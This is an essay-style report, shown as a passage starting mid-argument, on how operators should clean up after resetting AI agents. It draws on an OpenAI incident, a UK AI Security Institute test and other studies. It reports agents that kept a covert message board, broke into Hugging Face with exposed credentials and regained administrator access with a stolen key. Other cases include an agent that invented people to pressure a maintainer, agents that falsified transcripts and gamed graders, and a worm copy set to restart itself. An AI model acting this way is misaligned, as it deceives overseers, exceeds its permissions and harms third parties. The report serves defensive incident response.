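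OpenAI records no further return in the technical report, which came out five weeks after the second clean-up began. OpenAI changed nearly everything at once, so the lack of a recorded return doesn't show that withdrawing the model prevented one. Agents without access to a package store can't build a message board in it, whatever model they run on. Withdrawing OpenAI's internal research model a week earlier wouldn't by itself have prevented the return on 19 July, because that run used a different model.

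OpenAI kept GPT-5.6 Sol available to customers even though its agents used the board and reproduced one of the attacks on Hugging Face. The company defends this by saying that the public version runs with safeguards and a harness that the test version lacked, and that these make such conduct much rarer.

On 29 July, six days after reporting that the whole model family had been shut down, OpenAI found a checkpoint that was a working copy of the actor. A team evicting a human intruder doesn't have to look for copies of the intruder. Withdrawing a model also has consequences that changing passwords doesn't, and OpenAI lists delays to its most advanced training runs among them.

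### How far the evidence goes

OpenAI tested its models under unusual conditions. To measure the most they could do, it ran them without the filters that block dangerous cybersecurity work and let some of them reason for far longer than any customer could. It then asked them to exploit software, and a fair number of the tasks had no solution. OpenAI found that agents became more likely to join the board the longer they were allowed to work. A company that uses a coding agent to speed up its reports shouldn't expect a break-in like the one at Hugging Face. We can also learn very little from one incident about how often resets go wrong, so the case hardly bears on the third premise, about rarity.

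The figures for the message board are fairly reliable. The investigators had agreed to two days on site but spent six, over three visits. On the first visit they had about 285 transcripts, which they later found covered only around 30% of the relevant activity. By the third visit they had about 1,300, as well as the 1.2 million entries that made up the board. To check how complete this material was, they picked 100 messages at random and looked for the agent that had written each one. They found the exact action behind 93 and a likely author for six more.

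No human could read all of that in six days, so Wijk and colleagues had AI agents do most of the reading, using about $400,000 worth of computing credits that OpenAI supplied. These agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, the same model as some of the attackers. They made mistakes that the investigators took a while to notice, and they tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent they were reading about. The investigators saw no sign that the AI readers were lying, but say they can't rule it out. About 7% of the transcripts also contained small falsifications, because the agents in them had been practising ways to fake the record of their own actions. The counts of agents and messages are therefore more reliable than the accounts of what particular agents were trying to do.

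The evidence about the two clean-ups is weaker. The agreement with OpenAI limited the investigators to seven questions about the agents' behaviour between 26 June and 13 July. It excluded the company's response, its repair plans, the strength of its safeguards and how the behaviour arose in training. It also excluded everything after 13 July, including the second return and the second clean-up. The main source for all of these is OpenAI, which hired the security firm CrowdStrike to help check its key findings. Even within the period they studied, the investigators took OpenAI's word that the rebuild on 6 July erased the first board, and the interpretation of the first return depends on that claim.

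OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the investigators' report, and it allowed them to quote only thirty passages of the models' raw reasoning. The investigators say that, except where they note it, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. They took no payment. They acknowledge that they were aware the report might discourage other companies from inviting investigators in, and that this affected some of their drafting decisions, but they stand by their findings.

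On 25 July Clement Delangue, chief executive of Hugging Face, called for "radical transparency" and asked OpenAI to release the details of the attack for others to study, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*. When the reports came out, Patel objected that the outside investigation had left out the takeover of OpenAI's own systems, which he found more worrying than the attack on Hugging Face.

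Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, complained that OpenAI's technical report includes almost none of the models' actual reasoning and none of the reasoning of OpenAI's staff. The outside report and OpenAI's summary both quote the models, which partly fills the first gap. The second is more serious for anyone who wants to learn how to reset agents safely, because OpenAI hasn't explained why its staff thought on 27 June that the run could continue, or what persuaded them on 7 July that it was safe to start again.

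## When most of what an agent leaves behind was authorised

The first rule borrowed from evicting intruders is to remove everything the intruder made, because the intruder had no permission to make any of it. That premise is usually false for an AI agent, because its operator started it to make things.

An agent's authorised footprint is the part of its footprint that it had permission to make. The agent had permission to make something if the operator gave it enough access to do so and the operator's instructions didn't forbid it.

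An agent can stay within its permissions and still do something nobody wanted. In comments to NIST, Anthropic (2026) describes an agent with no access to email that passes on a message by editing the description of a calendar invitation. Another agent, barred from the personnel system, works out people's salaries from budgets and offer letters it was allowed to read. Anthropic argues that NIST's usual definition of an incident, which depends on a lack of lawful authority, doesn't fit such cases. *Securing AI Agent Systems* (Wallsten and Oh Lam, 2026), a roundup of more than 80 comments from the same consultation, reports that Microsoft made the same complaint. The definition of a control incident that US agencies published in October covers some of these cases. It helps people decide whether something has gone wrong, but staff still have to decide what to do with the changes an agent has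 made, such as the edited invitation.

For each thing in the footprint, they need answers to three questions:

- Did the agent have permission to make this?
- Did the task call for it?
- Does anyone still want it?

Staff know that something was unauthorised as soon as they know an intruder made it, because none of an intruder's work is authorised. An agent's work is often a mix of authorised and unauthorised items, and then knowing that the agent made something isn't enough to tell whether it was authorised.

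### Access wider than the task

Ordinary access controls check only whether an action is permitted. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Intent-Governed Tool Authorization for AI Agents*, give the example of an agent that can both read records and export them in bulk, because it needs each ability for some of its jobs. If a user asks only for a summary of recent records, a bulk export will still pass the access check, although nothing in the request justifies it.

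Zhu and Wang propose that a server turn each request into a short-lived certificate listing what the request justifies, then check the agent's actions against it. The certificate can narrow but not widen the agent's standing permissions. In 306 trials on made-up tasks, no unsafe action went through, though the system still accepted some excessive requests as drafts. A company that kept these certificates could also use them in a clean-up, because they would record what each request seemed to justify at the time.

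In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found that what an agent is allowed to do and what it needs can differ widely. It had run a cybersecurity challenge for agents on a simulated network 122 times across seven models. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, which occurred in 10 of those runs and were aimed at real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public open-source project and invented several people to press the project's maintainer into approving it, but the maintainer refused.

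None of these agents broke out of its sandbox. AISI had turned on internet access so that they could download tools, and it hadn't specifically told them to leave real people alone. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt also led the agent to believe it couldn't solve the challenge without going outside the intended scope. But agents sometimes behaved this way even when they had the instructions they needed. Bhushan (2026), in *AI agents don't have to break security controls to go rogue*, calls this an authority failure, because the agents could do more than anyone meant them to. OpenAI's agents, by contrast, defeated the controls that were supposed to contain them.

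AISI could give its agents internet access, but it couldn't authorise them to break the rules of GitHub, which hosted the open-source project. GitHub confirmed that some of the agents' actions broke its rules. So when an agent leaves something on another organisation's system, that organisation's permission matters as well as the operator's.

One agent also left public messages on GitHub offering to collaborate, with instructions for reusing accounts and other material it had left behind. Later agents found and used these. AISI and GitHub removed the material together. Nobody had a use for it, so the rule for intruders was right here. A policy of keeping whatever the access controls had permitted could have left the accounts in place.

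AISI's general security monitoring caught the unsanctioned activity because an agent had sent data through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. The Future of Life Institute (2026), which campaigns on risks from AI, therefore went too far when it told NIST that an agent misusing authorised access is entirely invisible to conventional detection. But the alert came on 28 July, three days after the unsanctioned actions began. AISI had also switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse, and it says it can't tell how likely such behaviour is elsewhere.

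### What people want now

It is often hard to say whether a task called for something, because that depends on what the user meant. *Protecting the System, Stranding the User* (2026) argues that software can estimate a user's intention but can never verify it, even afterwards. People's later feedback is a poor guide because the outcome influences it.

Whether anyone still wants what the agent left behind is easier to settle, because staff can ask someone with the authority to decide instead of reconstructing what somebody originally intended. The answer can also change when nothing else does. A test server may be essential on Tuesday and a waste of money by Friday, even though the agent did nothing wrong.

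### Ten things from a week's work

In this invented example, the software company from earlier gives a coding agent a week to build a page where customers can see their invoices. It tells the agent not to change the live system, although the agent's cloud key would allow it to. At the end of the week, staff reset the agent and find ten things it made.

| What the agent left | Had permission? | Task called for it? | Still wanted? | Best outcome |
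|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code for the page, awaiting review | Yes | Yes | Yes, by the programmers | Keep |
| Preview server | Yes | Yes | Yes, by the sales team | Keep |
| Nightly test job | Yes | Yes | Yes, by the testers | Keep |
| Memory note on running the tests | Yes | Yes | Yes, for the next agent | Keep |
| Script that exports invoices to a spreadsheet | Yes | No | Yes, by the accountants | Keep |
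| Deploy key for a preview server that no longer exists | Yes | Yes | No | Remove |
| Copy of the customer database | Yes | Yes | No | Remove |
| Spare server | Yes | No | No | Remove |
| Corrected tax rate in the live system | No | No | Yes, by the finance director | Check, then keep |
| Administrator account used to correct the tax rate | No | No | No | Remove |

(A deploy key lets a server fetch code from the company's repository.)

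If staff follow the intruder's rule, they remove all ten things. They don't wrongly keep any, but they wrongly destroy six, including the code that was the purpose of the work, and customers start getting invoices with the wrong tax again.

They might instead keep whatever the agent had permission to make. This preserves eight things, three of them wrongly: the database copy, the spare server and a working key that nobody needs. It also wrongly destroys the corrected tax rate.

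Staff who use all three questions make no mistakes, but only because the table gives them the answers. In practice, the testers may be on holiday when someone asks about the nightly job, and staff will remove it. They will leave the deploy key in place if it isn't on anyone's list.

Counting mistakes also treats them all as equally bad. The agent could probably rewrite the export script in a few minutes, but a leak of the customer database can't be undone. A company that worries mainly about leaks might therefore prefer the intruder's rule, with its six mistakes, to one that keeps everything the agent had permission to make. But the company can delete the database copy immediately and take longer to decide about the rest.

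The other two questions are useful even though what people still want determines every outcome in the table. If the agent lacked permission for something, staff should look for whatever else it did at the same time, which is how they would find the administrator account after starting from the tax rate. If the task didn't call for something, the company may want to tighten the next agent's instructions or access, because although the one spare server is harmless, next time there could be fifty.

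Some evidence suggests that careless removal is a real problem. Saul (2026), who runs the Amazon Web Services team that helps customers with security incidents, warns in *Incident Response Preparation for AI Systems* that containment can do more damage than the attacker. He says this happens when organisations haven't worked out in advance which parts of the business depend on which components. For example, stopping an agent can corrupt the data of systems that rely on it. He doesn't say in his slides how often this happens.

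In *Selective Revocation and Replay*, Uyar planted malicious instructions in files that a simulated agent would read, so that the agent saved them in its memory alongside useful facts. Wiping the memory stopped the attack, but the agent then couldn't answer any of the questions that depended on those facts. Uyar's method removes only the entries derived from the malicious file, then rebuilds the affected memories from clean material. This also stopped the attack, and the agent answered 75% of the questions correctly. Going back to an earlier checkpoint and replaying everything since then did equally well but took 17 extra model calls instead of 9.

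The selective method had two advantages that a real clean-up team may lack. Uyar specified which file was malicious, and the system had recorded the origin of every memory. When the agent kept its memory as a running summary, which mixes good and bad material, the selective method had to fall back on the checkpoint every time.

### An identity, a record and an owner

Before staff can sort the ten things, they have to know that this agent made them. Suppose the company's forty agents all log in to the cloud account with the same key. The provider's log records the key, the action and the time, but not which agent used the key, so staff can't pick out what this agent made. If they revoke the key, they also cut off the other thirty-nine agents. The credential that OpenAI's agents shared for its package store created the same difficulty.

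Shared credentials were a problem long before agents. A draft of NIST's catalogue of security controls calls for a process to reissue a group's credentials when somebody leaves the group. If some of the agents sharing a credential finish every evening, following this would mean issuing new credentials to the remaining agents every evening. Giving each agent its own credentials is much easier.

Agents can also be hard to tell apart from people. When an agent acts for a user, the log often shows only the user, according to *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a paper for the OpenID Foundation, which develops login standards. The company might then conclude that its finance director changed the tax rate. South recommends credentials that name both the person who delegated the work and the agent that did it. Bhushan likewise wants every log to distinguish the person, the agent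 and the program the agent runs in.

Many comments to NIST recommended giving each agent its own identity. Some of the companies recommending this also sell identity products, and Wallsten and Oh Lam warn that whichever design NIST favours could give its maker a lasting advantage. That is a reason to be careful about making one company's system the standard, but if forty agents shared one key, the log still wouldn't show which of them had acted.

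The agent's identity alone isn't enough to trace everything it caused. The agent may have asked a helper agent to rent the spare server, and the nightly test job may create files under its own identity. The company therefore needs a record of what each agent made and delegated, preferably one that the system writes as events happen and that the agent can't edit.

Anything the company keeps should then have a named owner. Saul recommends a human owner for every non-human identity, someone who understands both the technology and its purpose in the business. The same would help with servers and scheduled jobs. If the head of sales owns the preview server, staff at the next clean-up will know whom to ask. Without an owner, they will face the same question again, when fewer people remember the answer. A company can also make things expire unless their owner renews them.

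### Revoking a key and removing an identity

Revoking a key does not delete the identity it belonged to. When staff de-provision an agent, they delete that identity too, along with its entitlements, such as membership of the developers' group or the right to create servers.

South argues that revoking credentials isn't enough when an organisation retires an agent or suspects that someone has compromised it. If the company revokes the invoice agent's key but leaves its identity in place, the identity keeps all its rights, and any person or program that can issue it a new key can bring those rights back into use. Many companies already use a standard called SCIM to open and close employees' accounts across all their systems at once. South describes experimental work to extend SCIM to agents, so that a single deletion would remove an agent's identity everywhere.

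De-provisioning also has limits. Deleting the agent's identity may leave the administrator account it made working, because that account is a separate identity. If the preview server fetches its data using the agent's identity, the server will stop when that identity is deleted, so staff first have to move it to an identity that belongs to the sales team.

The successor should have a new identity. If it takes over the old one, it also gets any rights its predecessor accumulated, and the two agents' actions will be mixed together in the log.

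### Lu's coordinated shutdown

In *Safe AI Evaluation*, Lu (2026) turns much of this into a proposed procedure, called coordinated shutdown, for places that test AI agents. Lu works at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, and wrote the article after the incidents at OpenAI and elsewhere.

The testing environment keeps a record of the work each agent starts or delegates, including scheduled tasks and the permissions they use. Agents can't change the record. When the work has to stop, a controller uses the record to find related work, cancel running and pending tasks, switch off schedules and revoke access. The controller also disables saved instructions and changed settings that could start the work again.

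The order of steps matters here too. An agent could leave behind a program that starts a new task when the agent's regular signal stops. Stopping the agent would then trigger the task, so the controller has to disable it first. If the agent is running a service that must continue, a trusted replacement has to take over before the agent stops.

Next, an independent verifier checks for running processes, pending tasks and remaining access. The verifier doesn't have to be as capable as the agent, because checking whether a program is still running is much easier than doing the program's work. People then review any saved material that the next run will use, and use the verifier's findings to decide whether testing can resume.

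Lu acknowledges that the procedure depends on good records. Incomplete records make it harder to stop only the affected work, and the shutdown may interrupt unrelated tasks. The shutdown also may not be able to undo what an agent has already done on someone else's system, and AISI needed GitHub's help to do that.

The article doesn't report a trial, so we don't know how complete the records would have to be. Testing is also an easier setting than most companies have, because few people will miss an evaluation if an operator stops too much. The invoice agent's company, by contrast, has a sales team showing the preview server to customers. Even after a perfect shutdown, the company would still have the database copy and would need to decide whether to keep the export script, because Lu's procedure mainly stops activity.

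### Intruders who use real accounts

Intruders often work through valid accounts too. An intruder who has stolen an accountant's password appears in every log as the accountant, and the access controls allow whatever the accountant could do. One might therefore object that security teams already deal with traces of authorised activity, and that agents pose no new problem.

But the company authorised only the accountant, so once staff know which sessions were the intruder's, it can in principle disown everything done in them. Separating those sessions from the accountant's real work may take weeks, but staff only have to find out who did what. With the invoice agent, they can know exactly who made the preview server and still not know whether to delete it. The company can't disown the server either, because it gave the agent both the task and the key.

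OpenAI had given its agents access to its package store, but they entered Hugging Face without authorisation, using its users' exposed credentials. They were intruders there, so Hugging Face could treat whatever they left as an intruder's.

The objection does show that the difference doesn't depend on how an action looks in a log. If staff can't yet tell whether an agent or someone who stole its key created an account, they should investigate the account as they would an intruder's.

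### Why not treat the agent as a departing employee?

Employees also leave behind years of authorised work, and organisations handle this through offboarding. Open Security Architecture's *PS-04 Personnel Termination* reproduces the version in NIST's catalogue. When someone leaves, the organisation disables their access within a set time, revokes their credentials, holds an exit interview and collects keys and other property. It also *keeps* its own access to the information and systems the person controlled.

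Offboarding is much closer to what the invoice agent's company needs. When an accountant leaves, the organisation ends their access but keeps their work until it has a reason not to. Eviction would remove the accountant's spreadsheets along with their access.

NIST's rule for people who change jobs within an organisation may be an even better match, since a successor agent usually continues the same work. Under Open Security Architecture's *PS-05 Personnel Transfer*, the organisation may close the old accounts, open new ones and keep the old accounts' records accessible. The company could likewise give its next agent a new identity and only the memory notes that somebody has reviewed.

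The comparison with an employee begins to fail because an agent may not have the same people and controls around it. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) points out that organisations give trusted insiders a lot of authority, but within a wider system of institutional controls. An accountant has a manager, a contract, and colleagues who know roughly what she has been working on. If she opened an extra administrator account, somebody might remember why. If an agent worked alone overnight, there may be no colleague who can explain what it did, so the company has to rely on records it might not bother to keep for a person.

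The exit interview is also less useful. An operator can load a stopped agent's saved context, give it no tools, and ask it to list what it made. This is worth doing because the list may include something missing from the records. But the agent may no longer have the early part of a long run in its context, and some of OpenAI's agents falsified small parts of their transcripts, so staff should treat the list as leads to check.

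Timing is another difference. *PS-4 Personnel Termination*, a policy of the Texas university TAMU-CC, generally allows 72 hours after someone's last day to disable their access. An employee who has gone home is unlikely to do much with that access in 72 hours, but a program that an agent left running could create hundreds of accounts.

Organisations aren't especially good at offboarding machines either. The newsletter Resilient Cyber explains that OWASP, a software security nonprofit, includes improper offboarding in its ten main risks from non-human identities. The Future of Life Institute complains that agents commonly acquire broad credentials that last indefinitely and aren't automatically revoked when an agent misbehaves. A company that copies its existing offboarding process for agents may copy these faults too.

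### Rewriting the rule

For agents, the borrowed rule should be:

*End the agent's access, list everything it made or delegated, and remove whatever nobody with the authority to keep it will take over.*

Staff can revoke the agent's key as soon as its run ends, because the agent no longer needs it, whatever happens to its work. If something they want to keep depends on that key, they should give it a new one. They should also quickly remove keys, accounts and copies of sensitive data that have no owner, since these can do harm while people decide what to keep. They can wait longer before deleting an unclaimed server, perhaps switching it off for a couple of weeks first to see whether anyone complains.

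Staff should expect to remove anything the agent had no permission to make. They can make an exception, as with the corrected tax rate, only after a responsible person has checked the item and found out how the agent made it. When an agent has broken into a system, staff should save the evidence and then apply the original rule to nearly everything the agent made there.

Sometimes the records won't be good enough to separate one agent's work from another's. Staff may then have to remove all of it, as they would after an intrusion, even though this will destroy some things people wanted.

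## When things outlast a reset without anyone planning it

Under the second rule borrowed from eviction, staff search for hidden ways back in, because the intruder planned to return. An AI agent may have had no such plan, even if staff find a way back in. It may have left a program running or a key behind without considering what would happen after its run ended.

A leftover can be deliberate, accidental or reinforced. It is deliberate if someone made it to survive an interruption, as the people behind the malware Mini Shai-Hulud did in the spring of 2026. It is accidental if it is a by-product of the task, like the file an OpenAI agent left in the package store on 8 May while trying to fetch something else. It is reinforced if it comes from a habit that training rewarded, without any plan for it to survive, like the notes some of OpenAI's models habitually left in shared systems.

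To tell a deliberate leftover from an accidental one, we need to know what the actor was trying to do at the time. To show that training reinforced a leftover, we need to know how the model was trained, which a company that rents its model usually can't find out. If an agent has both a rewarded habit and a plan to survive the reset, the leftover counts as deliberate.

### How state gets past a reset

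Programs that an agent starts can keep running after a reset. A coding agent that builds a web page will often start a preview server in the background. If the session ends and nobody stops the server, it may run for as long as its machine does. Scheduled jobs, such as a nightly test, also outlast the session.

Other leftovers are text, such as notes, instruction files and settings. They do nothing until a program loads them, but a harness typically loads some of them at the start of every session. *Red-Teaming the Agentic Red-Team* (2026), a study of attacks on AI agents that do security testing, distinguishes "hard" from "soft" persistence. An attacker gets hard persistence by changing an application's code or configuration, or by planting a program on the machine that hosts it. Soft persistence works through an agent's memory or its skills, which are packaged instructions that it can load.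 It is less certain because a model has to read the text and act on it. The distinction is also useful for accidental leftovers, since a forgotten nightly job will run whether or not a model reads it, while a forgotten note may have no effect.

*Agent Team Work Zone* (2026), which describes a workspace for long-running teams of Claude Code agents, explains what happens to helper agents when a team's session stops. Their processes end, and anything held only in their contexts is lost. In releases before 2.1.178, a stopped helper's entry stayed on disk as a "ghost" that later runs had to deal with. Newer releases delete the team's configuration on exit but keep its task list, so a resumed session still has its tasks, and the lead agent can start new helpers to do the same work.

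An agent may also have requests in progress on other systems or have passed a temporary credential to another program. *Agent Operating Systems (AOS)* (2026) argues that ending an agent therefore requires fixed rules for cancelling requests, revoking credentials, closing sessions and saving a final record. If the system can't cancel a request, it should record how to make up for the request's effects.

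Finally, operators sometimes restore old state on purpose by resuming a saved session. This saves the agent from starting over, but it also reloads everything in the session, which may include the cause of the problem.

### Tests on three coding agents

Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Ring-0 by Default*, tested several of these mechanisms. (Ring 0 is the most privileged level at which a processor runs code.) They listed 116 mechanisms from operating-system textbooks and looked for a counterpart to each in AI agents. They found no counterpart for 65, most of which were protections. Documentation couldn't settle every question, so they also ran thirteen experiments, covering 25 of the mechanisms, on three command-line coding agents: Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex CLI and Google's Gemini CLI.

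Every run began in a fresh container with no internet access. All three agents used the same model, GPT-6.1 Sol. In some runs, a script issued the commands instead of the model, which showed what the harness would allow regardless of the model's choices. In others, the model made the decisions, and the researchers repeated each of those tests five times. A run had up to three stages, in which the agent wrote a file, resumed the session and read the file back. The researchers then inspected the container's processes and files themselves, because the agent's own tools might misreport them.

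In all three products, text saved in a memory file reappeared in the model's input at the next session. A note in the user's own memory file loaded in every project. Deleting the file didn't get rid of the note, because the session's transcript already contained a copy. A script stood in for the model in these runs, so nothing in them could have planned this.

Stopping a background task was less reliable. The researchers tried this five times on each product. Claude Code reported success and removed the task from its list, but the process kept running. Gemini CLI could list background processes but had no tool for stopping them, and its identifiers referred to the shell that launched each program, not the program itself. Codex CLI stopped the right process.

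Resuming a session in Claude Code brought back a scheduled task along with the conversation, although the task didn't run in the non-interactive mode the researchers were using. The agent's permission setting did not carry over. All three products accepted a forged entry in the saved transcript as if the user had typed it, in all eight runs of each. An operator who resumes a session therefore can't rely on the harness to check that its history is genuine.

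These tests show what can outlast a session, but not how often it happens in ordinary use. Five results out of five are compatible with a true rate as low as 57%, at 95% confidence. Newer versions of the products may also behave differently. Even so, the results undermine the assumption that if something survives, the agent must have meant it to. Operators also have good reason to check the machine itself, because a task can vanish from the agent's list while its process is still running.

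### Malware that used agents' start-up settings

The assumption that someone planned the return was correct for Mini Shai-Hulud, malware that spread through npm and PyPI, two public collections of software packages that programmers install. heise online's *Supply chain attack on TanStack* (2026) reports that the security company Socket dated the campaign to 29 April and linked it to the compromise of 42 packages from TanStack, a web-development project. Socket suspected a group named TeamPCP. According to VentureBeat, another security company, StepSecurity, blamed the same group because the tools resembled those in earlier attacks.

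The malware collected passwords and keys from developers' machines. It also wrote itself into the settings that Claude Code loads when a session starts and those that the VS Code editor uses when someone opens a folder. Sonar's *Mini Shai-Hulud targets AI coding agents* explains that the Claude Code settings took effect before the user typed anything, with all the agent's permissions, and showed nothing on the screen. The malware then searched the machine for other projects and altered their settings too. It also installed a separate foothold in the operating system as a backup.

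A developer who responded by starting a fresh session would have run the malware again. Uninstalling the infected package alone wouldn't have repaired the settings. Even a new container might not have helped if anyone had saved the altered settings to the project's repository.

NHS England told organisations to treat any system that had installed an affected package as compromised. It also told them to replace every credential accessible from that system, and to check both products' settings folders in every developer's home directory and every project.

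Human attackers planned all of this and used the coding agents as a convenient place for their foothold. The case supports hunting for footholds when a human attacker may be involved, but it isn't evidence that agents plan their own return. It also shows that a deliberate foothold can sit in an ordinary settings folder. Staff would have had a good chance of finding it by listing everything that loads at start-up, without guessing the attackers' intentions.

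### What training rewarded at OpenAI

After the July incident, OpenAI reviewed the written reasoning, actions and final outputs from millions of past runs. It found that agents in training had sometimes written notes into shared systems, often as external memory or to test how a system worked. Other agents found the notes, concluded that they weren't alone, and sometimes began using the same place to collaborate.

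OpenAI describes this as rare but says that training then reinforced it. The company trains its models to work together through an official collaboration tool, and it believes the habit began as a generalisation from that training. Agents had learned that cooperating was useful, and some kept cooperating by other means when they didn't have the tool.

OpenAI reviewed one of the training runs that contributed to its internal research model to see how the habit developed. The overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly flat, but the more serious forms, such as sharing data that agents weren't supposed to share, rose sharply as training went on. This can happen if the serious forms are a small part of the total. In a made-up example, if 100 runs in every 100,000 contained unauthorised messages throughout, the serious ones could rise from 2 to 20 without changing the total. OpenAI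 plots the serious forms on an expanded scale, which suggests they remained a small part.

The company also found that agents probed their surroundings more often as one of these training runs progressed. In one task, an agent had to publish a post on a practice social media site and make it show a particular time, but the site offered no way to set the time. The agent discovered that its browser had full administrative rights, used the browser to change a system file so that the agent had those rights too, then altered the time and was rewarded. A security team that found the changed file would probably take it for an intruder's foothold, although the agent changed it only to set a timestamp.

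We can't tell from the review what the agents intended. Reward makes an action more likely whatever the reason behind it, so an agent that left a note to help itself remember and one that left it for other agents could both end up with the same habit. OpenAI's reviewers could read the agents' reasoning, but the published rates count actions without separating them by motive. The rates also count communication, which may leave nothing behind if the messages disappear when the run ends.

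Even the claim about reward is partly an inference. A model usually becomes more capable during training, and a more capable agent might share more data because it has more worth sharing. To separate the effect of capability from the effect of reward, OpenAI would need to compare the run with a similar one in which such behaviour wasn't rewarded, and it reports no such comparison. Reinforcement is the most likely explanation for the rise, since some of this behaviour was rewarded, but the review doesn't give enough evidence to tell how much of the rise it explains.

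### When a note becomes an instruction

A note that an agent saves for later is harder to classify. Suppose the software company's coding agent writes itself a reminder in its memory file: "Nightly test needs the server. Restart it if it is down." The company then resets the agent and switches the server off to save money. The successor reads the note, finds the server down and restarts it.

The agent meant the note to last, since that is what a memory file is for. It didn't mean to keep its access after a reset, or to defy a decision the company hadn't yet made. The successor didn't plan anything either, because it was following what looked like a standing instruction. The server still came back after staff removed it, just as it would have if an intruder had arranged its return.

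The timing of a note can be equally misleading. *Is this machine playing?* (2026) describes an experiment in which coding agents ran for tens of hours. After a few hours an agent tended to become less active and get stuck in idle loops, so the researchers reset its session every hour. Five minutes before each reset, an automatic message warned the agent and told it to update its memory files. Anyone who saw only the hurried notes it left for its successor might conclude that it was trying to survive.

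Some notes do read like survival plans. *Mind Viruses* (2026), a study of ideas that spread between AI agents, reproduces text found in agents' memory files. One note promoted a cryptocurrency, addressed a reader with no memory of writing it, and explained that a "context wipe" had happened. Another was a "survival kit" with instructions for copying it into the reader's own memory file. The study attributes the exact copying to a kind of natural selection, since text that includes instructions to copy it word for word is more likely to arrive intact. This selection can make a note very likely to persist even if none of the agents that pass it on cares about surviving.

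An operator can test whether old notes are changing a successor's behaviour by running the same task with and without them. *SWE-Residual* (2026) uses this design for coding agents. One agent starts with the original code and another with everything a predecessor left, including its code, tests and notes. Both get the same request, system prompt, harness and budget, and nobody tells the second agent about the earlier attempt. If the second agent restarts the server and the first doesn't, the leftovers are the likely reason. Agents vary from run to run, so the comparison needs repeating a few times.

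### Signs of a plan

Concealment is the sign of planning that security teams know best. Mini Shai-Hulud ran silently, which fits a planned return, but legitimate users' start-up settings often run silently too. OpenAI's agents put messages into folder names, which looks like concealment but may just have been the easiest method available. Wijk and colleagues explain that the agents could do this with the minimal permissions they needed to install packages. An agent can also hide something for reasons unrelated to survival. OpenAI's models tried to tamper with records of their actions to fool automated graders, and the company found little evidence that they tried to thwart human reviewers.

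Redundancy can arise without anyone planning for the loss of a foothold, though it can also suggest that someone did. An agent that retries a failed command may leave three servers when it needed one, and engineers routinely build in redundancy to keep systems working. The lack of a second foothold isn't very reassuring either, since on 19 July OpenAI's agents used a single stolen signing key to make themselves administrators again.

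An agent's written reasoning is often the most direct evidence of what it was trying to do. OpenAI's models were highly explicit about their attempts to deceive the graders. But people can misread the reasoning, and agents had falsified small parts of some transcripts. Wijk and colleagues at first thought "PHASEONE" was a phase in one of the agents' projects. On their third visit they learned that it was an agent's name, and usually meant a later agent, the successor to PHASEONE10841. These were separate runs with the same task, though someone looking for survival plans might read more into the word "successor". Reasoning can also leave out a habit, because an agent may not need to think about something it does routinely.

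The last sign is whether the leftover helps with the task. In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026), researchers tested whether agents could break into machines on a contained network and copy themselves from one to the next. In two runs, an agent also arranged for its copy to restart if anyone stopped it. The researchers hadn't requested or encouraged this in the prompt, and they didn't count it towards success. They think the agent inferred it from the general goal of keeping a working copy running.

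The agent deliberately arranged for the copy to survive being stopped, probably to do the task well, just as someone setting up an ordinary web server would make it restart after a failure. So something relevant to the task may still have been deliberately set up to survive, and the task may even be the reason. An intruder can exploit this by giving a foothold a name and purpose that fit the work.

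The four signs are more convincing when they agree, as they largely do for Mini Shai-Hulud. For agents, they will often conflict. If planned returns are rare, even a fairly good sign will produce many false alarms.

### Does it matter who meant what?

A live key is dangerous whoever left it. The signing key in OpenAI's package store, for example, worked for later agents whether or not earlier ones had meant them to find it. Staff who find such a key should revoke it immediately, without first working out the agent's motives.

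However, the key they found may not be the only one, and where they should look next depends on how it got there. An attacker may have put a second foothold where staff are unlikely to check, and may have altered the records they would use to find it. An accident is more likely to recur in predictable places. If Claude Code left one process running after reporting that it had stopped, the company should look for the same thing on every machine where its forty agents work. A reinforced habit may appear wherever the same model runs, even under a different harness.

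The origin also affects how quickly staff must act on everything else. A person who planned to return may be watching and use another key as soon as the first stops working. A forgotten test job won't react, so staff usually have time to work out what depends on it before they switch it off. It can still do harm in the meantime, particularly if other agents can find its credentials.

What to do about the model depends mostly on how the leftover came about. If the harness caused it, replacing the model is unlikely to help, since notes came back in Li and colleagues' tests even when a script replaced the model. If training rewarded the habit behind it, cleaning up after one instance won't stop the next from doing the same, and the developer may have to retrain the model or limit what it can reach. If an agent planned its own return, the company has to consider whether a successor running on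 the same weights would share that aim.

An outside attacker is a different problem, because the model itself may be sound. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (Matsuoka, 2026) distinguishes between malicious instructions that an attacker hides in a model's weights, in its memory and in its harness. Replacing the model doesn't remove a malicious skill, and deleting the email that delivered an instruction doesn't remove the copy an agent has already saved. Matsuoka is analysing a possible attack and found no public case in which every stage had occurred, but the point about clean-up holds even if only some of the stages occur.

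Staff often won't know at first where a leftover came from. In that case, it makes sense to assume the worst about any access that still works, because replacing a key is fairly easy, but to wait for better evidence before blaming the model itself.

### A wider search

For agents, the second rule should be:

*List everything that can run again or that a later agent will read, and do not search only for what is hidden.*

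The list should come from the systems that hold each item, with the agent's own account as a supplement.

| What to list | Where to look |
|---|---|
| Running programs | The operating system's list of processes, on every machine the agent used |
| Scheduled jobs | The operating system, the cloud account and the agent's saved sessions |
| Notes, skills, instructions and settings | The user's folders, each project and the shared repository |
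| Old conversations | Saved transcripts, including copies of notes that staff have deleted |
| Delegated work | Helper agents' task lists and requests still in progress elsewhere |
| Keys and accounts | The records of whichever service issued them |

Staff should find out what starts each program, since a schedule may restart one they have stopped. They should also decide whether the successor should treat each piece of text it will read as an instruction. The note about the test server could stay in the memory file if someone changed it to say that the company had switched the server off and the agent should ask before restarting it.

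If there are signs of an outside attacker, or of an agent that planned its own return, staff should also do the older kind of search for disguised accounts and altered records. The list will improve that search, because staff can concentrate on whatever it doesn't account for.

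## When resets are routine and breaches are rare

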